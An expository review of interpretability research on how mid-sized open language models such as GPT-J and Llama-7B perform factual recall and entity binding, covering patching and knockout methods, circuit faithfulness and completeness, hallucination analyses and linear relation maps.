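# Factual recall and entity binding in mid-sized open language models: what was found and why it is incomplete

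## How these language models are built and how their internals are tested

Language models are neural networks that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Two of their abilities are factual recall, which means producing a fact learned in training, and entity binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity in the text at hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study both as they try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks by reading and altering their internal values. Much of the detailed work uses open models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run thousands of times with one internal value changed, as the methods described below require.

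*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tests factual recall with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tests entity binding with a text that puts seven objects in seven boxes. The text begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and ends "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". The objects are paired with boxes at random, so the pairing exists only in the prompt, and the weights can hold at most a procedure for looking it up.

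### From tokens to a prediction

The models in question are all transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so that one name may span several ("Pietro Mennea" becomes Piet, ro, Men, nea). It looks up a vector for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, as Geva and colleagues do, the update at one position is

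x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads of that layer add, and m(l) is what its MLP layer adds. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Each head has query, key, value and output matrices. It computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at that position and at every earlier one. It scales the match between the query and each key, then applies a softmax to get a weight for each position. The head averages the values using these weights, and its output matrix writes the result into the residual stream at the current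 position. A head therefore uses its query and key matrices to select positions and its value and output matrices to copy information from them. In the box prompt, a head at the final "the" might have a query that matches the key at "apple" and write "apple" at the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Earlier research described these layers as memories that store facts.

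Two models, GPT-J and Llama-7B, appear throughout this report. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads, for a total of 448 heads. Unusually, the MLP in each GPT-J layer reads x(l−1) directly, in parallel with attention, so it cannot use the output of the same layer's heads. Llama-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, for a total of 1,024.

### Reading and altering internal values

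*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The same example can illustrate all the tests.

Vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, takes the least computation of these methods. A researcher takes the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" after, say, layer 15 and multiplies it by the output matrix as though the model ended there. If "Rome" and "Italy" rank near the top, the vector contains information about them in a form the output matrix can decode. Geva and colleagues caution that the result is approximate, especially in early layers. The method is also purely observational, so a word may rank high in a vector that later layers never use. It also misses information stored in other formats.

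Activation patching is an intervention that needs another prompt for contrast, such as "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt, saves its internal vectors, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing one vector with the corresponding one from the Louvre run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts, so the choice of contrast determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that using an Italian version of the sentence as the contrast locates where the model represents the prompt's language. Contrasting a prompt about the Colosseum's city with one about its country locates where the model selects the attribute.

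The direction of the copying also matters. Denoising puts vectors from the intact run into the altered one to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts altered vectors into the intact run to test whether the originals were necessary. The two tests can disagree, because corrupting one of two components changes nothing if either is enough, and restoring one changes nothing if the answer depends on both. Heimersheim and Nanda add a warning about late layers. A vector from layer 20 that restores "Rome" already includes the results of earlier layers in the intact run, so its success does not show that layer 20 computed the answer.

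Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, sends the changed output along only one chosen path. For example, one could feed a head's output from the Louvre run into the query of a single later head, and leave everything else as it was in the Colosseum run, to test whether the earlier head affects where the later one attends. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to sets of paths and noted that localization finds the parts that matter but "does not consider what computations they perform".

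In their own trial, they used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers to test the standard explanation of induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The explanation is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find and copy the continuation. On a scale where 0% means no better than calling the induction heads irrelevant and 100% means the same loss as the full model on every example, the minimal version of the explanation scored 28.2%. Adding further paths raised the score to 48.6%. The scores were this low even though the network was tiny and induction is one of the best-understood mechanisms in the field.

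Attention knockout, from Geva and colleagues, cuts the connection between two positions by setting the matching score between them to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. If the probability of "Rome" falls sharply when the final "in" cannot attend to "Colosseum" in a band of middle layers, then necessary information passes directly between those positions at that depth. The experiment shows where the transfer happens but not what information is transferred. It can also miss a transfer, because the information may already have crossed in earlier layers that were not blocked. Geva and colleagues therefore block several neighbouring layers together, five at a time in GPT-J.

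Ablation removes a component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, which is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may depend on the component's average output as a constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. An average over many sentences of the form "The [landmark] is in" keeps the information that the sentence is about a landmark's location but loses which landmark it is. Mean ablation disrupts the model less, but it leaves in place anything that stays constant across the reference prompts, so the explanation need not account for it.

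### Faithful, minimal, complete

A circuit is a subset of model components that researchers claim carries out a task. They test this claim by ablating every component outside the circuit and measuring how well the model still performs the task. Prakash and colleagues define faithfulness as F(Cir)/F(M), where Cir is the circuit, M is the full model and F is the performance measure, in their case accuracy over 500 prompts. This ratio is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit achieves on its own.

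Minimality guards against padding. For each head v in the circuit, they switch off a set K of other heads and compute how much v still contributes:

(F(Cir without K) − F(Cir without K and v)) / F(Cir without K and v)

Heads that score below 1% are removed from the circuit. A completeness test checks whether the circuit is missing components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues define an incompleteness score, |F(Cir without K) − F(M without K)|, where F measures performance, Cir is the circuit and M is the full model. The score should be small for every subset K of the circuit, meaning that the circuit and the full model should perform about equally well when K is removed from both.

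Suppose a model answers 80% of box prompts correctly using three heads. Head P finds the position of the right object. Heads A1 and A2 each copy the object at that position to the output, and either one is enough. Without P, or without both copying heads, the model guesses and gets 10%. A researcher proposes the circuit {P, A1}. Alone it scores 80%, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1.0. Neither head is superfluous, since removing either drops the circuit to 10%. The incompleteness scores are as follows.

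| Heads removed (K) | Circuit accuracy | Full-model accuracy | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The missing head shows up only when A1 is removed. With three heads, researchers can try every subset, but the number of subsets doubles with each head added. For real circuits they have to sample, so a low score may only mean that they sampled the wrong sets. Minimality also depends on K. If the researcher had started from all three heads and tested A2 with everything else switched on, A2's contribution would have been zero and the researcher would have dropped it from the circuit, even though A2 is indispensable once A1 is switched off.

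Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the arrangement of A1 and A2 an OR gate and trace most incompleteness to it. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size favors keeping one branch and discarding the other, and the noising interventions that most discovery methods rely on cannot recover the whole gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness differently, by deleting the entire circuit from the model and checking that performance collapses. The invented circuit would pass that check, because deleting it removes P and leaves A2 with nothing to copy. Prakash and colleagues applied the stricter subset test to their Llama-7B circuit, which they describe as not perfectly complete.

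Faithfulness scores vary a good deal with how they are measured, so a score of 0.9 in one study may not mean the same thing as 0.9 in another. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into any faithfulness measurement, including the size of the components, the replacement value and the token positions. They compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same combination.

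An end-to-end account requires more than any of these numbers. It must state what every necessary step computes, from input tokens to output, and omit no component the model uses. For "Beats Music is owned by", it must explain how the tokens of the name yield information about the company, how "is owned by" selects the owner rather than the founder or the product, and how "Apple" gets the highest logit, covering the MLP layers as well as the heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reasonable list of criteria for strong experimental evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. An account can fall short of this standard and still be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hope that even substantially incomplete descriptions will help with tasks such as finding inputs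 that make a model fail.

### The GPT-2 small circuit as a yardstick

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, is the historical point of comparison. They described their work as the largest end-to-end attempt they knew of to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. The task is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all prompts. That logit difference serves as F.

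The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which use the output of previous token heads, also provide this signal. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and change the queries of the name mover heads so that they avoid attending to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and backup name movers take over when the regular ones are disabled.

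Wang and colleagues checked the roles one at a time, going into more detail than most earlier accounts of language-model behaviour. For instance, they computed what each name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

On its own, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Incompleteness scores were small when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they chose the set greedily to maximize the score, it rose to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The sets responsible mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. An earlier sign of trouble was that knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.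 Researchers now call this self-repair.

The circuit also did not cover the whole computation. The experiments never intervened on MLP layers except in a preliminary check, where the model could still do the task when any single MLP layer after the first was removed, but failed when all of them were. Those layers therefore do something necessary that the circuit does not explain. Wang and colleagues also say they do not understand the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads. When they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, and the S-inhibition heads began attending to the extra mention, which their analysis had not covered. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and reports that these circuits cluster by prompt format, which is another reason to doubt that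 one circuit covers the task.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) is the most damaging retest. It compared the circuit's choice of name with the model's choice, prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuit scored 0.956 on a normalised version of faithfulness and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right. On the prompts that the model gets wrong, it reproduced the error only 15.2% of the time. (With activations from other prompts in place of averages, faithfulness fell to 0.644, much as Miller and colleagues would predict.) Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads and added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised error reproduction from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The model made only 225 errors on those prompts,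 so the missing parts would barely affect an average over all of them. Geva and colleagues' study of factual recall in GPT-J could miss such parts too, because it kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly.

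## Factual recall in GPT-J: three steps from subject to answer

Geva and colleagues studied how a model retrieves a fact from its weights. They asked where information about the subject builds up, when it reaches the final position, and which component turns it into an answer. They tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They report GPT-2 XL in more detail, and GPT-J mostly follows the same pattern, with a few important differences. The prompts come from CounterFact, an existing dataset of short factual statements built for research on editing facts in models. Each model's sample contains only prompts it completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. A completion counts as correct if the next token is right, so "Wash" is enough for "Washington".

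In Geva and colleagues' account, GPT-J completes "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps. First, early layers, mainly the MLP layers, add information about the company to the vector at "Music", the last subject token. Second, information from "is owned by" moves to the final position. Third, attention heads in the upper layers at the final position read the vector at "Music" and write "Apple". Geva and colleagues call the first step subject enrichment and the third attribute extraction.

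No position can attend to later ones, so the model has to build up information about Beats Music before it reaches the words that specify which piece of that information to recall.

### When the subject and the relation reach the final position

Geva and colleagues treat every token outside the subject as part of the relation, which here means "is", "owned" and "by". They blocked attention from the final position to either the subject tokens or the relation tokens, in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They moved the window through the network and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell at each depth.

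In both models, blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the other positions had its effect in earlier layers, where it cut the probability by 35 to 45%. The relation therefore matters before the subject does, which fits the idea that the final position first assembles something like a query for an owner and then uses it to read the subject. The knockouts do not show what such a query contains, and this step remains the least explained of the three.

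A second analysis, which leaves the computation intact, gives similar results. It multiplies the vector at each position by the gradient of the answer's logit to estimate how much that position contributes at a given depth. For the Beats Music prompt, the subject tokens stay relevant until deep in both networks. "Owned" matters only in the first few layers, and by the last layer the final position has nearly all the relevance. On average across the dataset, the subject tokens remain relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the network.

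To find out which subject token matters most, Geva and colleagues blocked all the subject positions in GPT-2 XL except one. The prediction usually survived if the last subject token was left open, but its probability typically fell by 50 to 100% if that token was blocked. This makes sense because the last token is the only one in the name that can attend to the whole name.

The size of the drops depends on the method. Wider windows produce bigger drops, but the two peaks appear at nearly every window size from 1 to 21 layers. The exception is that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL has no noticeable effect. A more serious complication is that both models depend heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often blocks the first token too. When Geva and colleagues left the first token open, the largest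 drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, in the same order. The subject's true contribution is probably between the two figures, because leaving the first token open also leaves part of many subjects readable.

Blocking several layers at once reduces the information that gets around a knockout but may not stop all of it. For example, if the final "by" cannot attend to "Music", "owned" may still have picked up the information and passed it on. Geva and colleagues reply that a connection is critical if removing it hurts the prediction, even if some information takes another route. This argument works for large drops, but a small drop doesn't show that little information normally uses the connection, since the information may have taken another route when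 the connection was blocked. The knockouts are therefore good evidence that subject information crosses in the middle-to-upper layers, but poor evidence that none crosses earlier.

### Enrichment at the last subject token

To see what the vector at the last subject token contains when the final position reads it, Geva and colleagues projected the vector onto the vocabulary. For "Chromecast", the top tokens after layer 22 of GPT-J include "device", "Audio", "Wireless", "HDMI" and "Google". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 13 are vague ("Jr", "Archives", "ice", "ring"), but at layer 17 the list starts with "hockey" and "NHL".

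They turned this impression into a number, the attributes rate. For each subject, they used a keyword-search algorithm to retrieve 100 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia, and kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section. That left 54.3 paragraphs per subject on average for the GPT-J sample. They split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. The result was a list of 1,073 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-J and 1,154 for GPT-2 XL. The attributes rate of a vector is then

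attributes rate = |T ∩ A| / |T|

where T is the set of 50 tokens that rank highest in the vector's projection and A is the subject's list. If 20 of the 50 tokens are on the list, the rate is 40%.

At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers it is well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final position. A list of about 1,100 tokens covers roughly 2% of a vocabulary of 50,000, so tokens picked at random would score about 2%. The token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, give a higher baseline. The best-scoring token in each name averages 28.6% in GPT-J and 19.3% in GPT-2 XL, and the average of the name's embeddings scores 11.5% and 4.1%, respectively. Some of the association between a name and its Wikipedia page is therefore already in the embeddings, more so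 in GPT-J.

The rate measures topical relatedness, which is weaker than knowledge of facts. "Career", "National" and "Award" rank high for the American football player Joe Montana, but they would suit thousands of other people. A vector can also score well even if the answer to the prompt is not among its top 50 tokens.

To find out which components enrich the vector at the last subject token, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of either the MLP layers or the attention heads at that token, ten consecutive layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing early MLP layers cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J shows a similar trend at layer 22. However, ten layers are a fifth of GPT-2 XL and more than a third of GPT-J, and zeroing that many outputs may leave a vector unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so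 some of the 88% drop could be due to general damage.

They also looked inside the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL and found individual units whose output vectors promote words related to the subject. For example, one unit in layer 20 that is active for Beats Music promotes "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "software". They found these cases by manual inspection and left counting them to future work, so the examples only illustrate what enrichment might look like.

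All these readings rely on vocabulary projection, which is least accurate in early layers, where enrichment supposedly begins. A rising attributes rate could mean that the layers add information about the subject, or that they convert information already in the vector into a form the output matrix can decode. Geva and colleagues reply that poor projection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where projection is more reliable. This is a reasonable answer for the last few layers, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about the early ones.

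*Patchscopes* (2024) gives some reason for the doubt. It introduces a method that inserts an internal vector into a separate prompt and has the model continue from there. On six of twelve attribute-reading tasks, this method was significantly more accurate than a probe, a small classifier trained to read the attribute from the vector, and it did consistently better in early layers. Early vectors may therefore carry more about a subject than simpler methods detect. However, the inserted vector still passes through more layers of the model, which might do some of the enriching.

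In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out another weakness of the attributes rate, which is that it requires exact matches and so misses synonyms of the listed words. They instead used a separate language model to compare meanings, and counted a token as a hit if its meaning was close enough to that of any listed word. With over a thousand words on a typical list, this looser matching must also produce more accidental hits. Using this measure and knockouts of five layers, they confirmed that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more than the MLP layers. A different test, which replaced the attention outputs with corrupted ones, had little effect in those same models, and Choe and colleagues attribute this to a limitation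 of that test. The models they describe in most detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but their results are a reason not to assume that MLP-driven enrichment occurs in every transformer.

### Extraction at the final position

To name the owner of Beats Music, the model has to pick out "Apple" from the many related words already encoded in the vector at "Music". Geva and colleagues took the output that each layer's attention adds at the final position, projected it onto the vocabulary, and checked whether the top token matched the model's eventual prediction. They call each match an extraction event, and they ran the same check on the MLP outputs. The extraction rate is the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer.

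| Measurement | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate, MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Extraction rate, attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, with the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, with everything but the subject blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Attention, with only the last subject token and the final position open | 44.4% | 34.8% |
| Share of attention's extraction events where a head's weights map subject to answer | 30.2% | 39.3% |

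Attention accounts for more extraction events in both models. In GPT-2 XL, these events occur in the same layers where blocking attention to the subject does the most harm. Attention does more than copy the top word of the subject vector. Geva and colleagues found, in results they report mainly for GPT-2 XL, that the answer's average rank in the subject vector was 999.5 just before an extraction event, and that the attention output moved it to first place. A few very large rank numbers can inflate an average like this, so the typical answer may start closer to the top. Even so, a subject vector can have a high attributes rate while the answer ranks around 1,000, so the answer still has to be selected after enrichment.

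The rows with blocked positions support the account less consistently. In GPT-2 XL, leaving only the last subject token and the final position open gives a higher rate than blocking either the subject or everything but the subject. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is centred at these two positions. In GPT-J, the same restriction gives 34.8%, lower than the 45.6% with only the subject tokens open. The earlier subject tokens, or the first position in the prompt, which one of them often occupies, seem to contribute something in GPT-J that the last subject token and the final position do not replace.

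Attention in GPT-J still produces the right answer for 27.8% of prompts when the final position cannot attend to the subject. Information about the subject may be reaching the final position through the relation tokens. In other cases the subject may hardly matter, since a prompt about someone's mother tongue, for example, has only a few likely answers.

Another experiment on GPT-2 XL shows that extraction depends on enrichment. Geva and colleagues fed later attention layers an outdated version of the subject vectors, taken from the embeddings or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Outdated vectors at the relation tokens did less harm, except for raw embeddings, which lowered the rate from 0.68 to 0.05. Vectors from after the first layer gave 0.59, so the relation tokens are nearly ready after one layer, while the subject takes many. GPT-J gave consistent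 results. This experiment is better evidence for enrichment than the attributes rate, because it never projects an early subject vector onto the vocabulary. It tests whether the attention heads can use the vector, which is what matters for recall.

As for how a head gets from the subject to the answer, Geva and colleagues looked for the mapping in the weights. A head's value and output matrices multiply into one matrix, W, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. With E as the embedding matrix, they computed

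G = EᵀWE

which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "iPod" gives a score to each token that the head would promote if it attended to the raw embedding of "iPod". In one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, "Apple" is among the highest scores in that row. They counted a head as encoding a fact if the answer was in the top ten for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head met this test in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J.

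In GPT-2 XL, the mappings are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extract the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and Geva and colleagues describe them as "knowledge hubs" with hundreds of associations. This was a surprise because the common belief was that facts are stored in the MLP layers. Some associations look like geography, such as "Korean" with "Seoul". Others, such as "Sven" with "Swedish" and "Hiro" with "Japanese", are guesses from the sound of a name, not facts about a particular person.

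The matrix G is only an approximation, because a real head reads an enriched vector rather than a raw embedding. More importantly, 60 to 70% of the extraction events have no such mapping. In those cases the heads produce the answer, but how they select it from the subject vector is unknown. Research on linear relation maps tries to explain the selection.

Attention has no extraction event for 31.8% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 23.3% in GPT-J. A few of these prompts have an event in the MLP layers instead, and Geva and colleagues put this group at 10.2% in GPT-2 XL. If that is a share of all prompts, about 22% have no event of either kind. If it is a share of the prompts with an MLP event, which their wording suggests, the figure is about 29%. The model answered all these prompts correctly, so it must have produced the answers in some way that the test did not detect.

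The test may be too strict. It counts a layer only if the layer's output ranks the answer first, so if four layers each push "Apple" a little higher and none ranks it first, the count is zero. Geva and colleagues claim only that attention is the more prominent mechanism, and that they observed this behaviour in about 70% of predictions. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) instead measured how far each layer's output moves the final vector towards the answer. In successful recall, attention and the MLP layers contributed about equally, especially around layer 20. Attention's lead in the table may therefore be partly due to counting only first places.

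### Lucky guesses and wrong answers

Geva and colleagues limit their study to correct answers and do not defend this choice beyond presenting it as the study's scope. But a model can be right without recalling anything, and studying only correct answers cannot show whether the three steps also occur when the model is wrong.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. For 510 of them, the model could have used a shortcut, such as inferring a nationality from a name. For 365, the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. The paper classed only 478 as exact recall, and some of those may be lucky guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact and so gives no way to check whether the model answers consistently.

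They then built datasets that separate these cases. A prompt counted as exact recall if the subject was well known, no shortcut was apparent, and the correct answer was among the top three predictions for at least five different wordings. For shortcuts, they used invented people, such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi", whom GPT-2 XL assigns to Japan. When they repeated the attention knockouts on GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject reduced the answer's probability by 80% for exact recall, more than in the original study, and by 40% for guesses. Blocking the other positions in early layers reduced it by about 50% for guesses, but only 15 to 45% for exact recall. For shortcuts, blocking the subject made almost no difference, which is odd because those answers depend on a name. Either the name reaches the final position indirectly, through other positions, or the wording alone suggests the answer in many of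 these prompts.

Saynova and colleagues conclude that the original findings largely hold but average over exact recall and guesswork. The subject's role is stronger than in the original findings, and the relation's early role looks weaker. Their exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has only 191 facts from a few relations, and they acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts. They did not test GPT-J, whose CounterFact prompts presumably contain a similar mixture.

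In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J about 32,500 factual prompts from another dataset, and it got 26.6% right. They sorted the errors by the step that seemed to fail. If the true answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in any MLP output at the last subject token, they called the error an enrichment failure. If it did, the information was available, and they called the error an extraction failure. Of GPT-J's errors, 67.3% were enrichment failures and 32.7% were extraction failures. In Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, 77.9% were extraction failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models differ because GPT-J has less general knowledge.

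The split is useful, but the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. For GPT-J it is rank 502, while the average rank in the successful extractions that Geva and colleagues studied was 999.5. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Yu and colleagues take the best rank in any layer's MLP output. The difference is still some evidence that a model can sometimes extract an answer that ranks too low to pass this test, so some of the "enrichment failures" could be failures of extraction.

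Other errors go through all three steps without any apparent failure. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts and separated wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject from those that don't. An example of the first type is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", since Obama and Chicago often occur together in text. When they disrupted the subject vectors, the attention from the final position to the subject, and the final vectors, the same layers mattered for these errors as for correct answers. They acknowledge that part of this result is circular, because they had used an attention knockout to sort the errors. The other two interventions don't have that problem and gave the same result.

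Wrong answers with little connection to the subject showed a much weaker flow of information. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* likewise found that the subject position has minimal effect on the output when recall fails. So the three steps describe how a model retrieves a strong association with the subject, whether or not it is true. Cheang and colleagues found that this limits error detectors that read a model's internal values. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on Llama-3-8B's errors that had little to do with the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors of the Chicago type.

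## How the attribute is read out: linear maps and additive contributions

Geva and colleagues describe where the model extracts "Apple" from the vector at "Music", but they mostly don't explain how it selects "Apple" over the other information in that vector. Two later studies tried to explain this selection. One approximates the whole computation from subject vector to answer with a single linear map. The other splits the answer's logit into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers.

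### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treat the computation as a function F. Its input is s, the vector at the last subject token after some chosen layer. Its output is o, the vector at the final position after the last layer. F involves many layers of attention heads and nonlinear MLPs, so there is no guarantee that it is simple. Their hypothesis is that, as long as the relation stays the same, F is close to

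F(s) ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject.

They calculate W and b from the model's own derivatives instead of training them. Near an example subject s₁, calculus gives F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁(s − s₁). Here J₁ is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. They average over eight examples:

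W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The resulting W predicts changes in F that have roughly the right direction but are too small. In the four relations they measured, the real change in F between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times what W predicts. They therefore multiply W by a constant β, which is 2.25 for GPT-J.

Take the relation from a country to its capital. The researchers pick eight countries, compute the Jacobians and average them. To test the map on a new country, say Spain, they take the vector at "Spain" after layer 3 of GPT-J, compute βWs + b and apply the output matrix. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also multiply the Jacobian in the constant term by β, so that b becomes the mean of (F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ). This lets them rewrite the formula in a way that makes it easier to understand:

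βWs + b = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

This version of the map starts from the model's average output for the eight example countries and corrects it for how Spain differs from them. If β is too small, the average dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every country.

Faithfulness here means the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's, which is different from the faithfulness of a circuit. For capitals in GPT-J it is 0.88, averaged over 24 random choices of examples. Across all relations the average is 0.59, compared with 0.43 if β is 1 and 0.17 if β is 0, when the map ignores the subject.

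A faithful map could still read information that the model never uses. The causality test checks for this by running the map backwards. Suppose the aim is to make GPT-J answer "Tokyo" for Spain. With o and o′ as the final vectors for Spain and Japan, the researchers compute

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

and add Δs to the vector at "Spain". (They use an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of W, because the weak ones mostly amplify noise.) The edit succeeds if the model's top prediction becomes "Tokyo". For capitals, 99% of edits succeed. In the relations they plot layer by layer, the edits work about as well as pasting in the other subject's actual vector.

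### Which relations the maps capture

The dataset has 47 relations, of which 26 are factual. The rest cover common sense, language and social bias, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues evaluated only examples that the model answers correctly, and report robust maps for 48% of the relations. These are some of the scores for GPT-J:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
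|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Product to company | 30 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The 48% figure is too high for factual recall alone. Only 7 of the 26 factual relations score above 0.6, compared with 15 of the 20 other relations with published scores. One of the seven, the university a person attended, has an inflated score because only the first token counts and many answers begin with "University". Rohweder and colleagues found that a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, predicts "University" for 54 of the 91 people in that relation. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which fitted linear maps to Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, warns of a similar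 inflation whenever the model and the map both default to the same token.

The maps fail most clearly when the answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer. The number of answers can't be the whole reason, since the past-tense relation has 76 possible answers and its map scores 0.95. GPT-J correctly names the CEOs in the test set, so it must retrieve them in a way the map doesn't capture. The causality score for CEOs is five times the faithfulness score, so an edit can push the model towards a name even though the map usually can't produce the right one.

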